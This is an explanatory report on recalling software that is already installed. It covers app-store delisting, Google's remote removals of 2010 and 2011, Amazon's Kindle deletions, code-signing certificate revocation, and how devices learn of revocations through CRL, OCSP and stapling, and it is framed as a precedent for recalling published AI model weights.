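# Remote kill switches and certificate revocation as precedents for recalling distributed software

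## What recalling installed software involves

A software recall is an attempt to stop or delete copies of a program that people have already installed on their own devices. Recalls usually come from platform owners, companies such as Apple, Google or Microsoft that control the operating system and often the main program store. Most start because a program turns out to be malicious, though a new law or the theft of a publisher's credentials can also start one. Unlike a carmaker, which has to persuade owners to bring their cars in, a platform owner can often act without the device owner's help, because phones and computers regularly contact its servers and run security software it wrote.

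Platform owners have two main tools for recalling installed software. Remote removal is a command that deletes a program from a user's device. In revocation, the organisation that certified the program's publisher withdraws the certificate, and devices then refuse to run the program. Some AI developers now publish model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with this file and suitable software and hardware can run the model. If it proves dangerous, its developer faces the same problem as a platform owner, because other people already have copies.

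### Five acts that pass for removal

In October 2026 Google removed a fake Chrome browser from its Play store. The app had been downloaded more than 100,000 times, as Ofonagoro reported in *Google Play Removes Chrome Impersonator With 100K+ Downloads* (2026). This removal was a delisting, which stops new installs from the store but does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

The same thing happened to TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, in January 2025, when a US law obliged Apple and Google to stop distributing it. Apple ended downloads and updates for users in the United States, according to its notice quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed TikTok From the App Store* (2025). Installed copies stayed on their phones and stopped working that weekend only because TikTok had switched off its own service. A week later the service was running again,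 but the app was still missing from both stores (Dyos, 2025, *Used iPhones preloaded with TikTok are on sale for up to $50,000*). A publisher can stop every copy at once by switching off its service, but only if the program needs the publisher's servers to run.

Users can still get a delisted app from another source. Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021), in *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, tracked harmful apps on the phones of a security company's customers in 2019 and 2020, and found 3,553 that appeared in another store after disappearing from the first. Blocking new installs closes that route because the check happens on the device. Play Protect, Google's security service for Android, compares an app from any source with known malicious samples when the user tries to install it. According to Google's *On-device protections*, it warns users about suspicious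 apps and blocks installation "in extreme cases".

Once an app is installed, the mildest measure is to stop it from opening. Play Protect does this to the less severe harmful apps. A disabled app stays on the phone, its data remain recoverable, and the user can switch it back on. Some launch blocks may not stop every installed copy. When OpenAI planned to revoke a certificate for its Mac apps, it warned in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that macOS might block new downloads and first-time launches. The warning leaves it unclear what would happen to copies that users had already opened.

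Google automatically deletes only the most harmful apps. Its advice to users also mentions a much weaker response, a notification that leaves the owner to uninstall the app. On a Mac, the built-in antivirus program XProtect blocks known malware and moves it to the Trash, according to Apple's *Understand how XProtect works*. The file stays on the Mac until someone empties the Trash.

Deleting a malicious app doesn't undo what it has already done. It may have sent premium-rate text messages, copied private data or installed other apps. Apple treats repair as a separate layer of Mac security, after preventing launch and blocking execution, and XProtect includes a component that cleans up existing infections. That component can remove what is still on the machine, but it can't recover a password that has already been stolen. The device may also contain harmful apps other than the one detected.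 Shen and colleagues found that 21.6% of the 3.7 million affected devices had more than seven harmful apps over 14 months, though the data don't show whether one app brought in the next.

### How withdrawing trust stops a program

Deleting a copy requires a channel into the device and the authority to use it. Revocation needs less. It relies on a check that the operating system already makes before it runs a program, and that check rests on code signing, the practice of attaching a cryptographic signature to a program to show who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, set out the roles for the US standards agency NIST. In order, the steps are these:

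1. The publisher generates a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret (this is the signing key) and can hand the public key to anyone.
2. The publisher sends the public key to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks identities. The CA confirms who the publisher is and issues a certificate, a document that ties the public key to that identity and carries the CA's own signature.
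3. When a program is ready, the publisher computes its hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone changes the program. The publisher uses the private key to sign the hash, then ships the program, the signature and the certificate together.
4. On the user's device, a component called the verifier computes the hash again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. It also tests whether the certificate traces back to a CA that the device has on its stored list of trusted ones.
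5. The verifier looks up whether the CA has revoked the certificate, either in a downloaded list or by querying a server.

A thief who steals the private key can produce signatures that pass the mathematical test just as well as the publisher's own, and nobody can take the key back. Revocation leaves the program, the key and the signature exactly as they were. What changes is the result of the lookup. (Certificates also expire, but signed proof of the signing date can keep a signature valid past expiry, and for code-signing certificates the CA also picks the date from which signatures stop counting.)

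The digital-rights group EFF described how this works on a Mac. Apple finds that a developer has shipped malware, perhaps because someone stole the developer's keys, and revokes the certificate. The next time a user opens the app, a system service queries Apple's server, the server replies that the developer is no longer trusted, and the app doesn't open, though the file stays on the disk. Revocation is attractive as a recall tool because trying to open the app triggers the check, so Apple doesn't have to find out which Macs have a copy.

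Revoking a certificate stops an installed program only if the operating system checks for the revocation when the program is opened, notice of the revocation has reached the computer or can be fetched, and the user accepts the result. Gatekeeper, the macOS feature that vets downloaded software, lets users override its policies and open any program unless their employer's device management forbids it.

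The effect of revoking a certificate depends on the platform. In 2023, the code-hosting company GitHub decided to revoke encrypted signing certificates that intruders had copied, although it had found no evidence of misuse. GitHub (2023) told users that ten versions of its Desktop app for Mac and two versions of its text editor Atom would stop working on February 2. It said Desktop for Windows would not be affected, even though it was revoking the Windows certificates on the same day.

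As far as GitHub knew, every program that this revocation was going to stop was genuine. This can happen because code-signing certificates identify only the publisher and not any particular piece of software, according to the industry's rules, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026). A CA that withdraws trust from a certificate therefore affects the publisher's harmless programs along with the harmful one, unless the publisher signed them with different certificates.

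### Speed: from discovery to the last device

A recall's speed is measured by the time from the discovery of the problem until a given share of copies stops running. After somebody discovers the problem, somebody with the power to act decides to use it, the platform owner or certificate authority publishes the order, and each device receives the order and carries it out. Copies may spread unnoticed for months before discovery. Those months don't count against speed, although they determine how many copies there are to stop.

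Most published figures cover only one part of this timeline and are easily mistaken for the speed of a whole recall. Shen and colleagues found that harmful apps lasted an average of 77 days in Google's store. They measured from the first to the last installation they could see, so the figure includes the app's spread as well as the discovery and the decision. It is a lower bound because they saw only some phones. Their figure for phones is about 20 days from the first detection to the last (the paper's abstract gives 24). The security product on those phones could warn owners but couldn't delete anything, so the 20 days mostly measure how long owners took to act on a warning.

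*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) measured how long certificate authorities (CAs) took to publish revocations for Windows certificates after malware signed with them was discovered. The average was 171.4 days, raised by some very slow cases of up to 1,553 days, and the median was 38. Industry rules at the time gave a CA seven days to revoke after being alerted, unless the certificate's owner had good cause for delay. The study counted from when antivirus companies first detected the malware, so some CAs may not have known about it for part of the measured time. The figures exclude any further delay on users' machines.

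That last stage can be short for a machine that is switched on and connected. Play Protect scans phones once a day, and macOS checks for new XProtect rules daily by default. These intervals come from descriptions of the design, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, people account for more of the delay than machines do. GitHub detected its intrusion on December 7, 2022 and revoked the certificates 57 days later. OpenAI's signing process was exposed on March 31, 2026. The company announced this on April 10 and set the revocation for May 8 to give users time to update.

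The definition of speed uses a share of copies because an average can hide copies that last much longer. In Shen and colleagues' data, the most widespread family of harmful apps stayed on a device for less than five days on average, but on at least one device it lasted 414 days of the 416-day study.

### Completeness: a share of what?

Completeness is the share of all existing copies that a recall stops or deletes. The number depends heavily on what goes into the denominator, as an invented example makes plain. Suppose that a program exists in 1,000,000 copies, one to a device, all signed with a single certificate, which the CA revokes. Within a week 90% of the devices contact the platform, and 95% of those carry out the order:

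1,000,000 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 855,000

So 855,000 copies stop and 145,000 remain. Of the remaining copies, 100,000 are on devices that never made contact, and 45,000 are on devices that did but kept running the program anyway, perhaps because the check failed or the owner overrode it. The same week's work supports three different claims:

| What someone counts | Total | Stopped or revoked | Completeness |
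| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificates | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Devices that made contact | 900,000 | 855,000 | 95% |
| All copies | 1,000,000 | 855,000 | 85.5% |

A CA can truthfully report the 100%. A platform owner will tend to see the 95% in its own logs, since a device that never makes contact leaves no entry. Only the 85.5% measures the completeness that matters for a recall, and it is the hardest of the three to obtain because somebody has to know how many copies exist. There can also be more copies than devices. If a tenth of the owners keep a spare copy on a disconnected drive, there are 1,100,000 copies but still only 855,000 stop, so completeness falls to 77.7% although nothing has changed on the devices.

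In real cases, copies outnumber certificates by far more than in invented examples. Kim and colleagues matched 468 revoked certificates to 146,286 different signed files, or about 313 files per certificate, and each file may have been on any number of machines.

If 5% of devices never carry out the order, completeness cannot pass 95%, however long the platform owner waits, so such a recall never reaches 99% of copies. In this example, getting every device to make contact would stop another 95,000 copies, while getting every contacted device to comply would stop only another 45,000.

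The 145,000 are not a random sample of the original million. Some devices are offline, and others are out of date. XProtect, for example, cannot detect the newest malware on a Mac that has not fetched its latest rules. *Bitdefender finds preinstalled Android malware you can't uninstall, seen in 150 countries* (Paganini, 2026) reports on malware that was already on inexpensive phones when people bought them. Harmful apps also seem to last longer when they are copied to a new phone. Shen and colleagues traced 14,000 harmful apps that moved to 35,500 new Samsung phones through Samsung's transfer tool. These apps lasted 93 days on average on the new phones, compared with about 20 overall.

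Some people also keep a copy on purpose. After the TikTok delisting, owners offered phones with the app still installed for thousands of dollars, and in some cases as much as $50,000. Dyos could not confirm that anyone paid such sums, but the listings alone show that scarcity gave people a reason to keep copies they might otherwise have deleted.

Deliberately keeping a recalled program matters most when the people doing it are those the recall is meant to stop. Suppose, in the same invented example, that 1,000 of the million owners want the program in order to do harm, and that all of them take their devices offline. All 1,000 keep a working copy, whereas only about 145 would have if the recall had missed devices at random. The recall is 85.5% complete but has stopped none of the use that prompted it, and these owners' share of the working copies has risen from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

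The bias can also run the other way. A dead phone in a drawer counts as a surviving copy but harms nobody, so 145,000 may well overstate the danger. These groups partly separate over time, because Play Protect runs a full scan when a phone regains its connection. Phones that were merely out of range drop out of the remainder as they come back online, while those whose owners deliberately keep them offline stay in it.

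## Removing malicious apps from phones through the app store

Phones suit remote removal better than most computers do, because they are seldom out of contact with the store for long. The security researcher Oberheide (2010), in *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android*, described how Google's removal command worked after the company had deleted two of his own apps from his phone. The steps were these:

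1. The phone opens an encrypted connection to Google's servers, over mobile data or WiFi, and keeps it open all the time. It sends a short signal now and then to keep the connection alive, and it reconnects by itself whenever it moves to another network.
2. Once Google has decided that an app has to go, its servers send a removal message down the connection.
3. The store app on the phone receives the message and uninstalls the offending app. The owner doesn't have to agree to anything.
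4. A notification tells the owner that an app has gone.

The same connection handled ordinary installs. When someone tapped "Install" in the store, Google's servers sent an install message to the phone, which then fetched the app. Removal worked the same way but with a different message, so a store that delivered apps this way needed little extra software to remove them.

The command can still fail. A phone that is switched off or out of range does not receive it, and Weintraub (2011), in *Google to throw the kill switch on malicious apps*, noted that an owner could prevent a removal only by staying out of data range. The store app must also be installed and working, and it needs at least as much control over the phone as the app it is deleting. In 2011, Google encountered malware that had gained more control than the store app had.

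Oberheide was much more concerned about the install message than the removal message. An attacker who impersonated Google's servers might be able to make a phone install a malicious app, and one who broke into the servers could do the same to far more phones.

### Google's removals of 2010 and 2011

Oberheide had written his apps as a demonstration. One of them, RootStrap, periodically contacted a server and ran whatever code it found there. He wanted to show that an attacker could attract many users with an innocent-looking app, wait until somebody found a new flaw in the core of Android, and then send out code to exploit it before the phone companies distributed a fix. He put a copy in the store disguised as a preview of the next *Twilight* film, and about 200 people downloaded it in the first 24 hours. None of the code he sent them was harmful.

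After *Forbes* covered a talk Oberheide gave about this in June 2010, Google asked him to withdraw the apps, and he did. Later that day, the removal notices appeared on his phone. In *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*, Cannings (2010), Android's security lead, wrote that most users had already uninstalled the apps because they were practically useless, and that Google used its removal command on the remaining copies. A Google spokesperson said a few hundred people were affected, according to Dark Reading's *Google Remotely Deletes Two Apps From Android Phones*. Oberheide learned from Cannings that Google had apparently never used the command before.

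Cannings defended remote removal as a fast way to get a dangerous app off many phones in an emergency. Its first use was hardly an emergency, since the apps couldn't read private data and Oberheide, their author, had already withdrawn them. But RootStrap could have become harmful as soon as he, or anyone who took over his server, sent it different code, so deleting the leftover copies was reasonable even if it wasn't urgent.

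Google faced real malware eight months later. Somebody had hidden a program, which researchers named DroidDream, in dozens of apps in the Android Market, Google's app store at the time. Some of these were pirated copies of legitimate apps. Symantec, a security company, estimated that the apps had been available for four days, according to *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch* (Claburn, 2011). *An Update on Android Market Security* (Cannings, 2011) describes Google's response, and *Google Remotely Wipes Malware From Android Handsets* (Boulton, 2011) gives the dates.

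| Date in 2011 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late February | The apps appear in the store and stay there for about four days |
| Tuesday, March 1 | Google learns of them in the evening and delists them within minutes |
| March 2 to 4 | New installs from the store have stopped, but copies remain on phones |
| Saturday, March 5 | Google announces that it is deleting the apps remotely and sending out a repair tool |
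| Tuesday, March 8 | End of the 72 hours in which owners were to hear from Google by email |

Google thus took minutes to stop new installs and four days to start deleting the copies people already had. The 72 hours Cannings gave were the period in which owners of affected phones would receive an email, not a measured clean-up time. A second email was to follow within 24 hours of the repair. If Google kept to that schedule, the recall took about a week from discovery. His post doesn't include the number of phones on which the command worked, so readers can't work out how quickly or completely it removed the apps.

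It is also debatable when Google was first warned. According to LinuxInsider's *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better*, a developer had reportedly been trying to alert Google for more than a week. A commenter on Cannings's post objected that the early messages were complaints about pirated copies and didn't mention a security problem. If that is right, Google had received complaints about the apps, but the staff who handled piracy had no reason to pass them to the staff who handled malware.

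The website Android Police exposed 21 malicious apps, a security firm then found about 30 more, and Boulton reported that Google removed 58 in total. Estimates of the downloads ranged from at least 50,000 (Android Police) to as many as 200,000 (Symantec). The best figure, which a Google spokesperson gave to LinuxInsider, is about 260,000 people who downloaded one of the apps. DroidDream did nothing until somebody opened the app, and Google didn't know how many people had, so 260,000 is roughly an upper limit on the number of infected phones.

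### Why deleting DroidDream was not enough

Android normally runs each app in a sandbox, which prevents it from altering the rest of the phone. When a user opened one of the DroidDream apps, the malware used two known flaws to escape the sandbox and take control of the phone. It then installed a second program as if it were part of the operating system. Owners couldn't see this program or uninstall it without special permission, and it could remain after Google deleted the app that installed it.

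Google therefore sent affected phones a program, the Android Market Security Tool March 2011, which undid the changes the malware had made to gain control. Owners didn't have to do anything. Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps (update)* (2011) remarked on the irony of closing one backdoor through another. The repair depended on Google's ability to put new software on a phone without asking, which had worried Oberheide.

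Security specialists disagreed about whether the repair was enough. Jon Larimer of IBM advised owners to reset their phones to the factory state, because an intruder with full control can install components that don't show up in the phone's menus. Randy Abrams of the antivirus company ESET warned that the malware might have downloaded further components that would remain after the app was deleted. Dave Marcus of McAfee, another antivirus company, was more hopeful and thought Google could send further patches if needed.

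The tool did not fix the flaws, so a new app could have used them again. Google had fixed them in Android 2.2.2, but Weintraub wrote that almost no phones had that version, because manufacturers and mobile carriers had little incentive to update phones they had already sold. Google could delete an app from these phones more easily than it could update their operating system.

### How long harmful apps last when only the owner can delete them

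Other security companies have never had Google's removal command. Their Android products run as ordinary apps, which Android doesn't allow to delete other apps, so they can only warn the owner. Shen and colleagues measured what happens after these warnings. Their records covered January 2019 to February 2020 and came from 11.7 million phones whose owners had installed Norton's security app and agreed to share data. They checked 8.8 million different app files against VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products, and counted a file as harmful if at least four products had flagged it.

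The resulting average of about 20 days on a phone is more reliable than the 24 days in the paper's abstract, which no calculation in the paper supports, but it still has limitations. The researchers included only apps that they had seen at least twice on the same phone, which leaves out every owner who deleted an app right after the first warning and makes the average too long. The end of the study has the opposite effect, since an app still on a phone in February 2020 may have stayed for months more. The sample also includes only people who had chosen to install a security product. Norton's records could not show harmful apps that Google's protection had already blocked, so the average partly reflects what Google had missed or left alone.

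The averages for different malware families suggest why people ignored the warnings. Koler, which shows fake FBI notices, lasted about half an hour on average, and the screen-locking family Locker about four hours. Autoins and Airpush, which don't take over the screen in this way, lasted around three weeks. Shen and colleagues could only speculate about the reason, but the obvious one is that people act when malware gets in their way. A platform owner's ability to delete apps without waiting for the user therefore makes the most difference with malware that works quietly, because nothing prompts users to remove it.

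People also took longer to remove apps that came from a store they trusted. Apps from one malware family that imitates popular apps stayed on phones for 29 days when they came from Google Play, compared with 15 days for the family as a whole.

The study observed the stores indirectly, using the first and last installs in the same records. It counted an app as removed if no phone in the sample installed it again before the study ended.

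| Store | Harmful files seen | Average days from first to last install | Share that disappeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Play | 81,000 | 77.6 | 91.4% |
| Bazaar | 5,000 | 65.8 | 95.4% |
| Samsung | 10,000 | 52.6 | 91.3% |
| Huawei | 24,000 | 30.0 | 91.5% |
| Xiaomi | 11,000 | 29.9 | 92.2% |
| Oppo | 3,000 | 28.3 | 92.3% |

The average across stores other than Google's was 34 days. Google Play took longer by this measure, and the paper suggests that Google may give developers more time to remove offending code. Part of the gap could also come from the method. The more of a store's customers the researchers could observe, the more likely they were to catch both an early and a late install, which lengthens the measured period even if the store acts just as fast. The last column has a similar weakness, because an app that people have stopped installing looks the same as one the store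 has removed.

Delisted apps often reappeared in other stores, sometimes bigger ones. One repackaged app was in Oppo's store for two weeks in August 2019 and reached three phones in the sample. It then spent five days in the store of Vivo, another Chinese phone maker, and reached two. It was in Google Play from September until late January and reached 215. Harmful apps that moved into Google Play infected 3,003 phones there, about three times as many as in the stores they had come from.

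Most stores removed malicious apps faster when the apps had come from elsewhere. Those that moved into Xiaomi's or Oppo's store lasted about ten days, a third of the usual time, perhaps because antivirus companies could already recognise them. Huawei's store took longer to remove such apps, 64 days instead of its usual 30.

Restoring a phone from a backup can reinstall an app that the store no longer offers. An earlier study that Shen and colleagues cite attributed 4.8% of unwanted installs to restored backups.

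### What Google Play Protect now does by itself

These figures come from 2019 and early 2020, and from a security product that lacks Play Protect's power to disable or delete apps. According to Google's guide to its protections, Play Protect can delete a harmful app that has no benefit to users. It also blocks future installs, so the phone's owner can't reinstall the app from another website.

Google has since added a milder measure. Play Protect now takes away a potentially harmful app's permissions, such as access to photos, stored files and the camera (9to5Google, 2025). The app stays installed, and the owner can restore the permissions after confirming the choice.

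In 2025, Play Protect scanned more than 350 billion apps a day, according to Google's review of that year. The review also gives 2.8 billion as the number of devices covered by one of Google's fraud protections. If roughly that many phones were scanned, each had about 125 apps checked per day, which is plausible if every installed app, including preinstalled ones, was checked once a day. Real-time scanning also identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play.

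The fraud protection blocks an app during installation if it comes from a browser or a messaging app and asks for permissions that financial scammers tend to abuse. In 2025 it stopped 266 million installation attempts involving 872,000 different apps. Those figures cover only copies that never got onto a phone. The review includes no figure for installed copies that Play Protect disabled or deleted, and without one nobody outside Google can say how complete its removals are.

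Owners can turn Play Protect off, and scammers sometimes talk them into doing so over the phone. Google responded by preventing owners from turning it off during calls. Engadget's *Before you disable Google Play Protect, here's what you need to know* mentions reports that Google had removed risky apps installed from outside the store even on phones where the owner had turned Play Protect off. If those reports are accurate, turning it off stops the scanning but doesn't stop Google from deleting apps.

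Removing an app from the store can still leave owners to delete it from their phones themselves. In 2025, researchers at the security company Human exposed IconAds, a fraud scheme in which apps loaded hidden advertisements in the background and charged advertisers for them. The scheme generated an estimated one billion ad requests a day. Google removed more than 350 of the apps from its store, but Gizchina's *Google Removes Hundreds of Malicious Apps from Play Store* reported that the copies already on phones stayed there and owners had to find and uninstall them by hand. This was harder because some of the apps had no visible name or icon.

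Play Protect deletes the worst apps that its daily scans find, so Gizchina's explanation that it doesn't clean phones retroactively is wrong as a general rule. A more likely explanation is that Google ranks advertising fraud below theft or spying and, at most, warned users about these apps or disabled them. The delisting of an app doesn't show how Google will treat the copies already installed.

### Apps from outside the store

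Google's power to remove apps from phones began with its app store, but Android has always let people install apps from elsewhere, which is called sideloading. Google (2025) reported finding over 50 times more malware from sideloaded internet sources than among apps on Google Play. Play Protect can act against a malicious sideloaded app once Google recognises it, but the developer can release a slightly different one under a new name the next day.

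Google's developer verification is meant to make it harder for someone to return with another harmful app after Google has taken down the last one, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions*. Developers have to prove their identity to Google and register each app, along with the key they sign it with. By default, certified Android phones (those with Google's software and approval) will not install unregistered apps.

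The rule took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Reports from the following day differ on what it covered. *Google's new Android sideloading rules are live* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that phones in those countries were already blocking sideloaded apps from unverified developers. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) described a requirement for apps from participating stores. Google's answers support the second account, because they exempt direct sideloading from the first phase.

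The exemption is temporary. Google will start extending verification to the rest of the world in January 2027, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). It will begin with seven app stores, its own and those of six phone makers, and reach every source of apps over the following months. Registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installs, but malware may well be concentrated in the rest, so that figure is little help in estimating how much malware the rule will stop.

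As a way to recall apps, developer verification works like delisting on a larger scale. Until now, Google could delist an app only from its own store. Under the *Android Developer Console Terms of Service* (2025), Google may end the access of a developer who distributes malware, and an app without a valid registration may be blocked wherever it comes from. The terms don't specify what would happen to the developer's other apps, but Google will probably be able to stop new installs of all of them at once.

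Siddiqui, relying on a user's account, wrote that apps already on phones before the rule keep working and that Google doesn't delete them. They can't receive updates in the normal way. This could stop a harmless app from turning malicious through an update, but it will also keep security fixes from users of unregistered apps that were never harmful.

People who want an unregistered app can still get one. In Google's "advanced flow", they turn on the phone's developer settings, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and prove their identity with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Installing from a computer with ADB, a tool for developers, requires no wait. Phones that run independent versions of Android, such as GrapheneOS, don't check for registration.

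These exits make sense if the goal is to protect people from scams. A caller pressing someone to install a fake banking app can't easily keep up the pressure for a whole day. But the delay doesn't stop people who know what the app is and want it anyway, and who would therefore have resisted a recall. Verification will mostly help owners who would have welcomed one.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, tells Android users that their phone "is about to stop being yours." It also claims there is no way to opt out, but the advanced flow provides one. Its complaint about control is stronger, because Google will decide who may distribute apps to most phones on normal terms, including apps that never pass through its store. Developers who want full distribution will have to give Google their identity documents.

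### Who should be able to delete things from an owner's device?

People objected to Google's power to remove apps remotely as soon as it became visible, although presumably almost no one wanted to keep the malicious apps. In the comments on Cannings's post about DroidDream, one reader wrote that he would at least want Google to ask before removing an app he had installed himself. Another wondered what would happen if someone hijacked the removal command and used it against every app. A third expected governments to demand the removal of apps that helped an opposition organise.

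The contract gave these readers some reason for concern. Cannings presented the power as a defence against malicious apps, but according to *Privacy Issues with the Android Market*, an early study of the store, Google had reserved the right to remove any app installed through its store that broke any of its terms. Google chose to use the power much more narrowly in the public cases of 2010 and 2011.

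Apple has had the same kind of power over iPhones almost since its App Store opened. Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, confirmed in 2008 that the company could remotely delete apps and said he hoped never to have to. Apple can also revoke a developer's certificate, which is a separate mechanism. In 2025 it chose to leave installed copies of TikTok on phones, which suggests that it is reluctant to delete apps remotely for reasons other than malware.

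Amazon was less careful in July 2009, when it discovered that a publisher had sold Kindle editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* without holding the rights. It deleted the books from customers' devices and refunded the price. Customers were furious, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, apologised for what he called a stupid decision. A student sued because the deletion had made their notes on *1984* useless.

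Amazon settled the case later that year and accepted limits on what it could delete from Kindles in the United States. It could no longer take back books it had sold to fix its own licensing mistakes. It could still remove a book if the customer agreed or asked for a refund, if the payment failed, or if a court or regulator ordered it. Although the dispute was about ownership, the settlement also let Amazon delete or change a book where this was reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or the network, for example from harmful code.

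Chrome and Firefox can disable a malicious extension, a small add-on program for the browser, without deleting its files from the computer. Both browsers regularly download lists of bad extensions and switch off any that are installed. Firefox has a "soft" block that the user can reverse and a "hard" block that the user can't.

Disabling software remotely can itself harm users. In February 2021 Google disabled The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users that put idle tabs to sleep to save memory, after a new owner bought it and added suspicious code. Google had good grounds to act, but the recall made many people's sleeping tabs vanish, and they had to recover the addresses from their browsing history.

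The case for letting a platform company remove a program without asking the phone's owner is fairly strong when the program is plainly malicious. Phone owners leave malware with no obvious symptoms in place for weeks after a warning, and they can't uninstall a program they don't know about, such as DroidDream's hidden second program. An infected phone can also harm other people, for example by taking part in advertising fraud, so the decision doesn't affect only its owner.

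The objection is stronger when the company has its own interest in the removal, as Amazon did, or when a government is pressuring it. Limiting the permitted grounds for removal, as Amazon's settlement did, addresses part of this, but Google still decides which Android programs are malicious. Developers can appeal when Google removes their app from the store or Play Protect flags it as harmful, but a phone owner whose copy is already gone can do little except look for another copy.

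Disabling an app but letting the owner switch it back on avoids most of the harm from a mistaken block, because the owner can restore the app with a few taps and loses no data. It also leaves more malicious apps running, because owners can override the block. Some who do will be right that the app is safe, some will be following a scammer's instructions, and a few will want the app because of what it does.

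## How devices find out that a certificate has been revoked

After a certificate authority (CA) revokes a certificate, devices continue to trust it until they receive notice of the revocation. Engineers have tried several ways of delivering that notice. Most published measurements concern websites, which prove their identity with the same kind of certificate that software publishers use. Browsers check a website's certificate when they open a connection using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

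A device's list of trusted CAs consists of root certificates. CAs rarely use the keys for these roots, which are their most important keys. They use them to sign a small number of intermediate certificates, and use the intermediates' keys to sign certificates for customers. Revoking a customer's certificate affects one website or publisher, while revoking an intermediate affects every certificate beneath it.

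### Downloading the CA's list

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file containing the serial numbers of certificates that the CA has revoked. Certificates normally include the web address of the list that covers them. The device downloads the file, checks the CA's signature on it and looks for the certificate's serial number.

Each revocation list includes the date when the next one is due, and a device usually reuses its copy until then. If a device downloads a list a week before the next one is due and the CA revokes a certificate an hour later, the device may accept that certificate for almost seven more days.

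More frequent downloads would shorten this gap, but the files are large. MozillaWiki's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* warns that a list can grow to several megabytes, which the browser would have to fetch before displaying a page. For that reason, Firefox doesn't download CRLs to users' computers. In August 2025, the CAs that Firefox trusts had about 3,000 active lists with a combined size of 300 MB, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. The lists covered some four million revoked certificates, at about 75 bytes each. To stay current, a device had to download whole lists again, including the entries it already had.

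CAs also make mistakes in publishing their lists. On May 29, 2025 the Indian company eMudhra published CRLs for six of its intermediates that it had signed with the wrong keys. eMudhra (2025) reported that it identified the error on June 6, after an email from Sectigo, another CA. During those eight days any device that checked the signature would have rejected the list, leaving it no better informed than if there had been none. (Researchers have found faults in the lists for code-signing certificates too.)

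### Asking about one certificate at a time

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids the large download. The device queries the CA's server about a single certificate, and the server returns a short signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

The browser has to wait for the OCSP response before it can finish connecting. Mozilla found that OCSP requests delayed the connection by a median of 100 milliseconds. As Firefox replaced OCSP with a list stored on the computer for up to 80% of its checks, the median time to set up a TLS connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds, though other changes during the rollout may have contributed. If something blocks the request, the page can stall for up to 15 seconds, according to MozillaWiki.

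OCSP also reduces privacy, because each request shows the CA the user's internet address and which website they are about to visit. Browsers usually send these requests unencrypted, so anyone who can watch the network can see this information too. If an operating system uses OCSP to check programs, the server's operator can learn which developer's software a person opens and when.

An OCSP answer can be days out of date. The CA sets when each answer expires, and Firefox would accept an answer about a website's certificate for up to ten days. An attacker who has stolen a website's key can save a "good" answer just before the CA revokes the certificate, then keep presenting that answer, with its genuine signature, until it expires.

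### What to do when no answer comes

Status servers break down and networks lose messages, so a device needs a rule for certificates it can't check. Under soft-fail it accepts them, and under hard-fail it rejects them. Firefox used soft-fail by default for OCSP. It waited two seconds for an answer, or ten for extended validation certificates (for which the CA checks the owner's identity more thoroughly), and accepted the certificate if none came.

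For websites, soft-fail makes the revocation check nearly worthless against a deliberate attack. To use a stolen website key, a thief has to get between the victim and the real site, for example by running a fake WiFi hotspot. From there, the thief can also block the browser's request for the certificate's status. The browser waits two seconds, gives up and connects to the impostor.

Hard-fail closes this hole but makes every website depend on its CA's status server. Suppose that the server works 99.9% of the time. In a 30-day month it is down for about 43 minutes:

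30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2

For those 43 minutes, browsers with no stored answer would refuse every site that uses the CA, even though nothing is wrong with the sites. An attacker could also take the sites offline by flooding the status server with traffic. Hotel and airport WiFi often blocks all other traffic until the guest logs in, so if the login page is encrypted, the browser can't check its certificate before login.

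Firefox let users switch to hard-fail, which rejects a certificate when the revocation check gets no answer, but few organisations would want to make it the default for everyone. Even a check designed to let programs run when the server is unreachable can delay their opening if the server is slow, as happened on Macs in 2020.

Soft-fail is more useful for recalling programs than for protecting connections to websites. Someone who signs malware with a stolen key usually has no control over the victims' networks, so most connected computers will learn that the certificate has been revoked and refuse to run the malware. But owners who want to keep a recalled program can keep it running by blocking the status server's address.

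### Letting the website supply the proof

With stapling, a website fetches the OCSP answer itself and sends it to visitors along with its certificate. The website can't forge the answer, because the CA has signed it. Visitors no longer have to contact the CA, which removes the extra delay and keeps the CA from learning which sites they visit. One answer serves every visitor until it expires.

Stapling alone doesn't stop an attacker with a stolen key. The attacker can send the revoked certificate with no answer attached, then block the browser's own request to the CA. To prevent this, a website owner can ask for a "must-staple" certificate, which contains an instruction to reject it unless a valid answer is attached. Without one, Firefox displays an error instead of sending its own OCSP request.

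Must-staple is a form of hard-fail that tolerates short outages. If the website's current answer from the CA is valid for another five days, the CA's server can be down for four days without any visitor noticing. An attacker who has a recent "good" answer can likewise keep using a revoked certificate until that answer expires.

Short-lived certificates achieve almost the same result with fewer parts. If the CA issues certificates that last only as long as an OCSP answer would, the website replaces its certificate every few days and doesn't need to prove its status. Firefox skips revocation checks for certificates valid for less than ten days. Once the CA learns of a theft, it refuses to issue the thief another certificate, and the stolen one soon expires. A thief can use a stolen seven-day certificate for at most a week after the CA learns of the theft, and for half a week on average if thefts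 come to light at random times.

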